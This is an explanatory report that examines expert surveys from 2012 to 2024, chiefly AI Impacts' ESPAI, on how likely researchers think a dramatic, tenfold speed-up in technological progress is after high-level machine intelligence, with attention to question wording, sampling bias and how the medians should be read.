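# Expert estimates of the chance that AI makes technological progress ten times faster

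## What researchers ask about AI and the rate of technological progress

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Many of its questions are about when machines will be able to fold laundry, write a bestseller, or do everything that human workers do. Respondents also estimate how likely it is that, once machines can do everything human workers do, technological progress in general becomes dramatically faster, for example ten times faster. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 20% for a speed-up within two years and 80% for one within thirty.

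Both figures rest on a sentence of about thirty words, and several of those words allow more than one reading.

### The wording

In its tenfold question, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asks respondents to "assume that HLMI will exist at some point." They then judge how likely it is that "the rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase ...". They enter two percentages, a two-year answer ("Within two years of that point?") and a thirty-year answer ("Within thirty years of that point?").

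AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It excludes tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and it tells respondents to "Think feasibility, not adoption." AI Impacts kept this definition in its fourth survey, which it ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site.

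The AI Impacts definition is stricter than the one Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used for the same term in a survey of 2012 and 2013. Their questionnaire, which appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), described a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The best scientists could still be far better than such a machine. Under the AI Impacts definition, no scientist would be better or cheaper than machines at any task, apart from exceptions like jury service.

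It is less clear what respondents picture when they read the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so forecasts for the two milestones should be close. Yet the combined forecast of 2023 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) say they do not know what causes the gap. In the preprint of that paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) drew on their experience of testing the questions to suggest that people may include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. If so, some respondents answered the tenfold question with a purely mental HLMI in mind, one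 that could design an experiment but perhaps not carry it out.

Both answers are conditional probabilities because the opening instruction tells respondents to assume that HLMI arrives. A respondent who thinks HLMI is centuries away can therefore still answer 80%. Estimating the chance of a speed-up by a given date also requires a forecast of when HLMI will arrive. Suppose a person gives HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and gives a dramatic speed-up a 20% chance within two years of HLMI, whenever it arrives. The chance that HLMI arrives by 2047 and the speed-up follows within two years is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. For some people, the 20% could instead depend on the arrival date. They might expect HLMI in 2030 to follow very rapid progress and HLMI in 2090 to follow long, slow progress, but the survey collects a single two-year figure for both cases.

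When AI Impacts asks when HLMI will arrive, it tells respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but its tenfold question doesn't include this assumption. A war or a worldwide ban on AI research in the years after HLMI would therefore count against acceleration, and respondents who considered such events a real possibility should have lowered both answers to the tenfold question.

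### When the clock starts

The two-year and thirty-year periods begin when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists. HLMI is defined by what machines can do, not where people use them, so the periods may begin well before it has changed how anyone works.

Suppose HLMI becomes feasible at the start of 2040. Laboratories and firms need three years to buy enough computing hardware, rebuild their procedures and win regulatory approval, and the pace of technology rises tenfold in 2044. That outcome would count toward the thirty-year answer but not the two-year answer. The words "more cheaply" in the definition of HLMI make a long delay somewhat less likely, since employers would save money by switching. But even if the price per task is low, there may be few machines at first. A low two-year answer may therefore reflect doubts about how quickly factories, hospitals and ministries can adopt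 AI as much as doubts about AI itself.

### What "ten times faster" could mean

The questionnaire does not define the rate of global technological improvement. In a later block, on the causes of AI progress, AI Impacts warns respondents that "progress in AI capabilities" is an imprecise concept and invites them to interpret it as they naturally would. Progress in technology as a whole is surely no more precise a concept, but the questionnaire gives no such warning about it. Respondents could, however, explain their interpretation in an optional comment box.

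One natural reading of "the rate of technological progress" is the number of new drugs, materials, devices and methods invented each year. A tenfold rate would then mean as many inventions in a year as we now get in a decade. But a count treats a better bottle cap and a vaccine alike, so AI could multiply the number of patents by ten while daily life changed little.

Progress can also mean improvement in particular technologies, such as a lower price of computation or more energy stored per kilogram of battery. AI Impacts uses this approach for computing hardware elsewhere in the questionnaire, where it describes a fivefold fall in cost as about half as far as a twentyfold fall on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the rate of progress is how often the price halves. If the price of a component halves every two years, a tenfold rate means that it halves about every ten weeks. This definition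 is exact for one component, but measuring "global" improvement would require averaging over thousands of technologies, and it is unclear how to weight them. Some measures, such as the cruising speed of airliners, have hardly changed for decades and would still change very little at ten times the rate.

Economists would probably think of productivity, the amount an economy produces from given labor and other inputs. At an annual growth rate *g*, productivity doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. From a starting level of 1, growth of 1% and 10% a year compare as follows.

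| Annual growth | Time to double | Level after 2 years | Level after 10 years | Level after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 70 years | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.35 |
| 10% | about 7 years | 1.21 | 2.59 | 17.4 |

Over thirty years, productivity would rise by about a third at the lower rate and more than seventeenfold at the higher rate.

Productivity is the hardest of these readings to satisfy, at least for the two-year answer, because an invention raises productivity only after people use it. Productivity growth also differs from growth in gross domestic product (GDP). *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports on a survey of economists, technology workers and forecasters. In that survey, the fastest AI scenarios could bring GDP growth not seen since World War II and a fall in the share of people who work. Output per worker would then grow faster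 than output.

### Levels, baselines and the word "e.g."

A higher level of technology is different from a higher rate of progress. Suppose HLMI lets firms fix a backlog of inefficiencies, productivity rises by 21% over two years, and growth then drops back to 1%. The world is permanently richer, but progress is no faster than before. During those two years, the jump looks the same as the start of a lasting tenfold acceleration, because two years of 10% growth also raise productivity by 21%. The question doesn't specify how long the higher rate must last, so a respondent who expected only the jump could reasonably have counted it or left it out. A tenfold rate also doesn't mean technology that is ten times as good. Productivity takes about 24 years to reach ten times its starting level at 10% annual growth, compared with about 231 years at 1%.

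The question also leaves the baseline unclear. "Increase" most naturally means an increase over the rate just before HLMI, but many respondents will have compared the future with the time of the survey. These baselines give different results if weaker AI speeds up progress before HLMI arrives. Suppose productivity grows 1% a year today and weaker AI raises that to 3% by the time HLMI arrives. A tenfold increase would mean growth of 10% a year measured against today's rate, but 30% measured against the rate just before HLMI, which is fast enough to double productivity in under three years. A respondent who expects most of the acceleration to come before HLMI should give a probability close to 100% if the baseline is today's rate, but might give one close to zero if it is the rate just before HLMI.

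The "e.g." in the question makes the factor of ten an example of "dramatically", not a threshold. One respondent could count a fivefold increase as dramatic, while another counts only a tenfold one. Since some people will have used the looser standard, and nobody had reason to use a much stricter one, the medians are more likely to overstate than to understate the probability respondents would give to a strict tenfold rise. The preprint by Grace and colleagues labels these results "explosive progress", a stronger phrase than any in the question.

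Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on methodology that her team tested questions by having people take the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant. This should have caught confusing wording, but it can't ensure that everyone reads a question the same way. She also says that the questions have stayed almost identical from one survey to the next, so loose wording affects comparisons between years less than it affects the interpretation of any single figure. A stricter question, such as one about productivity statistics, would have required machine-learning researchers to forecast a number that few of them follow.

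### Three events that are easy to confuse

The tenfold question is about technological progress in general. Readers can easily confuse it with questions about faster progress in AI alone or about the arrival of AI that far surpasses humans.

All of these draw on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, the better AI improves it further, and progress keeps speeding up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to what might follow once AI systems take over AI research and development. AI Impacts presents the idea to respondents as an argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technology, including AI itself, and in less than five years this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude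 faster". Respondents rate how likely the argument is to be broadly correct, and the median choice has been "about even chance", which covers 41% to 60%.

Faster AI progress is the narrowest of the three events. It means that AI systems improve more in a year than they used to, whatever happens to medicine or transport. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI models themselves. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can hardly check the figure. Even if the figure is right, it concerns one product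 at one company, so it does not mean that technological progress as a whole is a fifth of the way to a tenfold speedup.

For technological progress in general to speed up, more research effort must also produce more technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that it would. Global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labor of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. On this argument, once the AI total begins to rival the human one, overall research effort will grow at roughly the AI rate, which is enough to drive a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years. That is a tenfold rate lasting most of a decade, whereas the ESPAI question doesn't specify a duration. The argument depends on how well extra thinking converts into working technology when experiments, factories and clinical trials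 take time.

Apart from its question about faster technological progress, AI Impacts asks how likely it is that machine intelligence will be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. A note explains that machines qualify if they are either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. In both 2022 and 2023, the median answers were 10% and 60%, compared with 20% and 80% for faster technological progress. According to the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, each participant received only one of the three questions on an intelligence explosion, so these figures come from different people, who did not have to reconcile them. The figures are still compatible, because a very large number of machines only somewhat better than human researchers might speed up technology a great deal without any of them being vastly better at everything.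 It is also possible that vastly better machines would not speed up technology as much, if they had to wait years for the results of drug trials, for example.

The argument question also differs from the tenfold question. An even chance that the argument is right is compatible with a two-year answer of 20%, because the argument allows up to five years, starts from AI doing nearly all research and development without mentioning HLMI, and claims only that the loop "could" have this effect. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not overall expect an intelligence explosion but gave the possibility substantial credence. That is consistent with a thirty-year answer of 80%, because a speed-up that takes decades to arrive need not come from an explosive loop.

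Experts in the same survey can also hold similar views on AI but different views on its consequences. In a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger and Kuusela (2026) found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mostly because they had different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would advance.

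## The first survey with two-year and thirty-year horizons, 2012 to 2016

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines than people can, and repeated redesign would leave human intelligence far behind.

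Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. He also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Both claims were his own judgement rather than the result of a poll of experts. The century ended without such a machine, which counts against his date but not his argument, since the argument concerns only what happens once the machine exists. His argument also includes no estimate of how long each round of redesign would take, so it is compatible with an explosion that takes two years or fifty.

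Early polls of experts mostly asked about dates. *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which reports a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, lists several of these polls. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at an adult human level. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 participants estimated when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never".

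The poll reported in *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) came closer to the later design. Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 forms at a conference on machine intelligence, asking participants to name a milestone after which they would expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. One participant answered, "An AI that is a human level AI researcher". The question already had a condition and a time limit, but it concerned the period before human-level machines rather than what would follow them.

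### Four groups and their answers

Müller and Bostrom, both at the University of Oxford, sent their questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

- PT-AI: people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller organized. Most did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily.
- AGI: people at two Oxford conferences of December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like a human's. Most did technical work, and the group was committed to building general AI.
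- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

The questionnaire began by defining high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machine intelligence that can do most professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom wanted a definition based on behavior, and they avoided familiar terms such as "singularity" because these might associate the survey with a particular camp. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions that exist or the professions in which most people work.

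Respondents first gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. They then assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and estimated the chance that, within two years and within thirty years after that, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". Müller and Bostrom call this superintelligence but left the word out of the question. The last two columns below give the median answers.

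| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Superintelligence within 2 years | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 10% | 60% |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 15% | 90% |
| EETN | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 5% | 50% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 10% | 75% |

Some people belonged to more than one group. Müller and Bostrom invited them once but counted their answers in each group, so the 170 answers presumably came from slightly fewer people.

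The overall thirty-year median of 75% is higher than the median of every group except the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 answers (42%) and had a median of 90%. Averaging the four group medians, so that each group counts equally, lowers the thirty-year figure by eleven points to about 64% and hardly changes the two-year figure, which becomes about 9%.

Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. This describes the pooled sample reasonably well but is a poor description of the most-cited researchers, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of this happening.

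Individual answers also varied widely. Across all respondents, the mean was 19% for two years and 62% for thirty, with standard deviations of 24 and 35 percentage points. The largest possible standard deviation for a mean of 62% is about 49 points, which would require everyone to answer either 0% or 100%. The two-year mean is above its median because a minority gave much higher probabilities than most. The thirty-year mean is below its median because a minority thought superintelligence unlikely even after three decades.

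### What the design settled and what it left out

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist. This separated disagreement about when HLMI will arrive from disagreement about what will follow, which questions about dates combine. It also meant that even the 28 respondents (16.5%) who said HLMI would never become 90% likely could answer. The two-year and thirty-year horizons distinguish people who expect a sudden jump from people who expect a slower climb. Müller and Bostrom interpret the results as indicating a low probability of a "fast takeoff" and a significant probability of superintelligence within thirty years. They do not explain why they chose these horizons.

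*Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of online notes from 2014 on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes the survey as probably the best then available. The notes also propose a new survey, with more respondents and a higher response rate, that would again cover the speed of takeoff. Katja Grace and her colleagues reused the condition and both horizons almost word for word in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). They used them for the tenfold question and for a question on machines "vastly better than humans", which is closer to Müller and Bostrom's original question.

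Müller and Bostrom asked how capable machines would become and did not ask about the rate of technological progress. The 10% and 75% are therefore estimates of something different from the 20% and 80% that AI Impacts later found for the tenfold question.

The survey is also only a weak test of Good's argument, because respondents did not say how they expected superintelligence to come about. In Good's account, machines design better machines. But if human engineers kept improving HLMI at the usual pace, with little help from the machines, it might well surpass every human in most professions after thirty years. A respondent who expected this could have answered 90%. Ordinary engineering could achieve much less in two years, so the two-year answer is better evidence of how many experts expected a feedback loop.

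A machine that only just meets Müller and Bostrom's low bar for HLMI may be a mediocre AI researcher, or unable to do AI research at all. It would be further from superintelligence than a machine that meets the stricter AI Impacts definition. Someone answering under both definitions, with the same views about the future, should therefore give a lower two-year probability under Müller and Bostrom's.

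### The choice of experts

The survey is open to an obvious objection, because Müller and Bostrom chose many of their respondents from people already interested in the subject. About two thirds of the answers came from the two conference groups. Müller and Bostrom concede that the AGI group "appears already biased" toward expecting HLMI. The PT-AI group, however, probably leaned the other way. One of that conference's keynote speakers, the philosopher and well-known AI critic Hubert Dreyfus, refused to take part. He called the questionnaire biased and wrote that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was "misguided".

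If other sceptics refused as well, the medians would be too high. To check, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 people at random who had not answered, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email. Three replied. The two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than the rest of their group, and Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected it later, though they admit that the sample is too small to be confident. The check offers little reassurance, because the objection is about people who don't answer, and the other 25 still did not. Müller and Bostrom also report the comparison only for the arrival of HLMI, not for what comes after it.

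In March 2016, Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society that gives the title to people with long records of major contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that AAAI sent his single question to 193 Fellows and 80 answered. Etzioni gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose "never".

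Etzioni presented these answers as a refutation of Bostrom, because he considered anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the two surveys were entirely consistent. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and still worried about the risks. He and Dafoe also quoted Bostrom as saying that the medians in his own survey put too little probability on late dates. Etzioni answered in November 2016 that his article had offered "unique data", and that he and his critics still differed on many details.

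Dafoe and Russell are right that the two surveys' results are consistent. The median TOP100 respondent gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2050, but Etzioni's 25-year period ended in 2041. Superintelligence cannot come before HLMI, so this respondent would have given it less than an even chance by 2041 and would naturally have chosen "more than 25 years". The median AGI respondent, who gave HLMI an even chance by 2040 and superintelligence a 15% chance within two years of HLMI, would have done the same. Both enthusiasts and moderate sceptics could therefore have chosen Etzioni's most popular answer.

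Etzioni's poll doesn't help much with what happens after HLMI either. A Fellow who expected HLMI in 2045 and superintelligence in 2046 would have chosen "more than 25 years", and so would one who expected HLMI in 2030 and superintelligence in 2080, although the first expected the step to take one year and the second fifty. The 25% who chose "never" are more informative, because their answers suggest that a sizeable group of established researchers rejected superintelligence altogether. But some of them may have thought HLMI impossible, while others may have expected HLMI but nothing far beyond it. Only those who expected HLMI would clearly have answered close to 0% to Müller and Bostrom's thirty-year question.

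In early 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at UNSW Sydney, surveyed 200 authors from two major AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of a news article about AI. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) objected that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 answers came from leading AI experts. He kept Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and their three probability levels, so his dates are directly comparable with theirs.

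| Respondents | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Müller and Bostrom, TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Walsh, AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh, robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh, non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

At the 50% level, Walsh's AI experts gave a date 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's whole sample, whose date was closest to that of Walsh's non-experts. This supports the objection, because one might have expected recent successes in AI to make the dates given in 2017 earlier. But the choice of experts may not explain the whole difference, since at the 90% level even the TOP100 group gave a date 39 years earlier than Walsh's AI experts. Walsh's respondents had first judged whether computers would soon automate each of 70 occupations, which may have made them think harder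 about the obstacles. They also chose from a short list of dates ending in "after 2100" and "never", so the medians of 2109 and 2118 depend on how Walsh treated answers with no exact year.

Experts who predicted later dates were not necessarily right. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* compares public predictions by AGI researchers with those of other AI researchers and finds the AGI group more optimistic, probably by no more than a few decades in the median. It notes that people who work on general AI may be optimistic because they know more about it.

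Walsh did not ask what would follow HLMI, so his survey cannot directly correct the 10% and 75%. In the earlier survey, the AGI group gave the earliest date for an even chance of HLMI and the highest probabilities of superintelligence at both horizons. PT-AI came next on all three measures, and the two groups with the latest date, EETN and TOP100, gave the lowest probabilities. If the same pattern held among Walsh's experts, their answers would have been nearer to the TOP100 group's 5% and 50% than to the pooled figures. But this is a guess based on four groups, and the TOP100 medians come from only 29 answers.

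## The 2016 survey and the tenfold question

Many of the answers behind Müller and Bostrom's thirty-year figure came from people already committed to building general AI. In May and June 2016, Katja Grace and four colleagues ran a survey that used the same two horizons but selected participants only by where they had published. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that they contacted 1,634 researchers with papers at the 2015 NIPS and ICML, two of the leading machine learning conferences, and that 352 (21%) responded.

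### Who answered and which questions they saw

Researchers with strong views on AI might be more eager than others to fill in such a survey, so Grace and colleagues left its content and goals out of the invitation email. They also promised confidentiality and kept the survey to about twelve minutes. According to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, they sent $250 to every tenth person who completed it.

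After the survey, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 406 respondents and 399 researchers who had not responded. They don't explain why 406 exceeds the survey's 352 responses, but some people may have started the survey without finishing it. Both groups came from much the same parts of the world. Respondents had spent less time in the field, 8.6 years on average against 11.1, and had fewer citations, 2,741 against 4,528. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, and neither seniority nor citations predicted when people expected HLMI. They report no such check for the acceleration questions, and comparing careers can't show whether nonrespondents held different opinions.

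The questionnaire had seven parts, so twelve minutes allowed less than two minutes for each. The acceleration questions were the second part. AI Impacts warned participants that many of the questions involved substantial uncertainties and asked only for their "current best guesses". A third of respondents said they had given little or very little thought to when HLMI would arrive, and they had probably not thought much harder about what would follow it. Only about one participant in ten had the chance to comment on how they understood the acceleration questions, and about one in ten had the chance to list the considerations behind their answers, so the survey collected few reasons for the estimates.

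Each participant received a random selection of the questions, so differences between the medians are unlikely to reflect different kinds of respondents. The 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues lists 225 answers to the tenfold question, 232 to the argument question, and 213 or 214 to the question about vastly better machines, depending on the horizon. The total is about 670 answers from 352 people, or 1.9 each, so most people probably received two of the three questions. AI Impacts left out the answers of a few people who may have seen a slightly different version of the tenfold question in an early round.

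Participants also received randomly assigned questions just before these. Most estimated when HLMI would arrive (259 answers). The rest estimated when machines could take over four named occupations, including truck driver and surgeon, and then all occupations (97 answers). Roughly a quarter of participants therefore first read the definition of HLMI at the top of the acceleration questions, just after answering questions about occupations.

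### Three ways of asking about acceleration

| Question | What it takes as given | What respondents judge | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | HLMI will exist at some point | Whether global technological improvement dramatically speeds up | A percentage for two years and another for thirty |
| Vastly better | HLMI will exist at some point | Whether machine intelligence is vastly better than humans at all professions | A percentage for two years and another for thirty |
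| Argument | Nothing about HLMI | Whether the case for a feedback loop is broadly correct | One of five bands, from "quite unlikely" (0–20%) to "quite likely" (81–100%) |

The argument question combines a mechanism with a timetable. The mechanism, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, is fairly easy to accept because better researchers normally make more discoveries. The timetable of less than five years is much more ambitious, because each improvement must lead to the next quickly enough. Someone who accepts the loop but expects it to take twenty years might either call the argument "broadly correct" because of its mechanism or reject it because of its timetable.

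The argument question also assumes that AI systems will eventually do nearly all research and development, so a respondent could think this very unlikely and still choose "quite likely".

The question about vastly better machines covers a second advance after HLMI, from machines that are better and cheaper than people to machines that are "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". It doesn't mention research or inventions, so respondents could expect the advance to come from a feedback loop, ordinary engineering or cheaper hardware.

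For both questions that ask for percentages, AI Impacts fixed the number of years and let respondents supply the probability. This choice made a difference elsewhere in the same survey. Participants asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 50% chance of existing gave a median answer of 40 years, while others asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. The survey did not ask how many years after HLMI a speed-up would become as likely as not. If the choice affects answers about acceleration in the same way, that question might have produced a faster forecast than the 20% and 80% suggest.

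### The answers

The middle half in this table leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of answers. Grace and colleagues report it only for the two-year answers. For the argument question, it follows from the share of respondents who chose each band.

| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, within two years | 20% | 5% to 50% | 225 |
| Tenfold, within thirty years | 80% | not reported | 225 |
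| Vastly better, within two years | 10% | 1% to 25% | 213 |
| Vastly better, within thirty years | 50% | not reported | 214 |
| Argument broadly correct | "about even chance" (41–60%) | "quite unlikely" to "likely" | 232 |

The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of answers, was 5% to 50% for the two-year tenfold question. About a quarter of respondents (about 56 people) gave 5% or less, and about as many gave 50% or more. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19 and a 50% chance is even odds, so the two ends of the range differ by a factor of 19 in odds. The range for vastly better machines, 1% to 25%, is narrower in percentage points but wider in odds. Its ends are odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 3, which differ by a factor of 33.

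Because the respondents disagreed so much, 20% is a poor description of what any particular researcher thought, although it may still be a good estimate of the median opinion. If the 225 respondents were a random sample of the conference authors, the true median would very probably lie between the 98th and 128th answers, ranked by size. A larger sample would narrow that margin but wouldn't reduce the disagreement. The range also doesn't show whether opinions were spread evenly or formed distinct groups, or how much of the spread came from people interpreting "dramatically increase" differently.

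Respondents may not have known how much they disagreed with one another. AI Impacts asked some of them how much their view of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist differed from the typical AI researcher's. More than half answered "not much", although forecasts of that date varied enormously. AI Impacts did not ask them the same question about acceleration.

On the argument question, 12% chose "quite likely", 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely". The most common answer was the most sceptical one. AI Impacts later put the share who chose "about even" or higher at 51%, so the median only just falls in that band, and would have been "unlikely" if a few respondents had answered differently. Replacing each band with its midpoint gives an average of about 43%, which is probably a better summary than "about even chance".

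### Was explosive progress "possible but improbable"?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) says that researchers saw explosive progress in AI after HLMI as "possible but improbable", and the 2018 journal version keeps the phrase. Both versions support it with the two-year medians, 20% and 10%. They put the 80% in an appendix and omit the 50% for vastly better machines within thirty years, which AI Impacts published on its website.

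The phrase fits the two-year answers, since a person who gives an event a 20% chance thinks it probably won't happen but easily could. Even for those answers, it doesn't fit the views of at least a quarter of respondents, who gave a dramatic speed-up within two years at least a 50% chance.

It doesn't fit the thirty-year answer. The median respondent gave an 80% chance of a dramatic speed-up within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. When the 2022 survey produced the same median, Grace (2022) wrote that technological improvement "will probably (80%) dramatically increase" in that period.

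Stressing the word "explosive" doesn't fully defend the earlier phrase, because the thirty-year answer also covers sudden changes that come late. The 2017 paper does introduce an intelligence explosion as the idea that AI systems will "quickly" become vastly superior to humans once HLMI exists, and a speed-up that builds over three decades isn't quick. But suppose little happens for twelve years after HLMI, perhaps because there are too few chips, and then progress becomes ten times faster within a year. Most people would call that explosive, yet it would count only toward the thirty-year answer. We can't tell from the survey how much of the 80% respondents assigned to cases like this.

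The argument question is the closest to a question about an explosion, because its five-year limit applies to the feedback loop itself, however long after HLMI the loop begins. Respondents split almost evenly on it, which is weak support for "improbable". Grace and colleagues wrote about explosive progress in AI, but the 20% is about technology in general, and the 10% is about how capable or cheap machines will be. A more accurate summary would be that researchers thought a dramatic speed-up in technology was unlikely within two years of HLMI and likely within thirty.

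### Why a speed-up seemed likelier than vastly better machines

Respondents gave the tenfold speed-up a 20% chance at the shorter horizon and an 80% chance at the longer one, compared with 10% and 50% for vastly better machines. Neither event requires the other, so the answers are consistent, but the 30-point gap at the longer horizon needs explaining.

The word "all" probably explains some of the difference. The answer is no if there is even one profession in which machines are better than people but not vastly better. Some professions may not leave room for a vast improvement in quality. If good human bus drivers almost never crash, a machine that never crashes is only slightly better. Technological progress is a total, so very fast progress in chips, software and chemistry could make up for slow progress elsewhere. A speed-up may also require only a large enough number of HLMI systems,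 whereas vastly better machines require a further advance by definition. Respondents could also count a speed-up of less than ten times as "dramatic".

By contrast, the note that machines may be "vastly cheaper" instead of vastly more capable gives the bus-driving machine another way to qualify, which should have made it much easier to answer yes for a thirty-year period. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, AI Impacts told participants that computing hardware had become twenty times cheaper in ten years. At that rate, the computing for a given job would cost 1/8,000 as much after thirty years. A machine that was barely cheaper than a human worker when HLMI arrived would by then be vastly cheaper, at least in work that needs no robot body and little energy. The median answer was only 50%, so many respondents probably overlooked the note, expected hardware prices to fall more slowly, or were thinking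 of physical jobs.

The word "professions" may also be a cause, because participants expected the automation of occupations much later than that of tasks. When AI Impacts asked participants to give years for fixed probabilities, those asked directly about HLMI gave it an even chance of arriving within 40 years. Those who had first considered individual occupations gave full automation of labor an even chance within 90 years. They gave the automation of AI researchers alone an even chance within 50 years, which is also later than HLMI, although AI research presumably consists of tasks.

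Together, these medians imply that machines would master the last occupations about fifty years after HLMI. Anyone who believed this would doubt that machines could be even slightly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of HLMI, let alone vastly better. The forecasts come from different people, and few would defend both after comparing the definitions. But if the word "professions" makes respondents similarly cautious, it would lower their answers about vastly better machines without affecting their answers to the tenfold question, which doesn't mention jobs.

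AI Impacts could have tested these explanations by changing one word at a time, for example by asking some participants about "most professions". Müller and Bostrom had used that wording, and the median thirty-year estimate among the most-cited researchers they surveyed was also 50%. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of "all", because they also set a lower bar for HLMI.

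## The repeat surveys of 2022, 2023 and 2024

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. The medians for the tenfold question stayed at 20% and 80%, although respondents' forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between those two surveys.

### The second and third surveys

AI Impacts ran the second survey from June 12 to August 3, 2022. It listed everyone who had published at ICML or NeurIPS (the new name of NIPS) in 2021, divided them at random between its own survey and one run by another team, and emailed the roughly 4,271 people in its share whose addresses it could find. It received 738 responses, some partial. Baobao Zhang and colleagues had run a similar survey in 2019 but changed many questions and the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts considers much of their data not directly comparable.

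The third survey took place in October 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Invitations went to authors from six venues instead of two, and 2,778 people took part, almost four times as many as in 2022. However, fewer people answered the tenfold question than in 2022, because each participant received at most one of the three acceleration questions and about two thirds received none. The table gives the median answers that Grace and colleagues report, with the number of respondents in brackets.

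| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold, within two years | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Tenfold, within thirty years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
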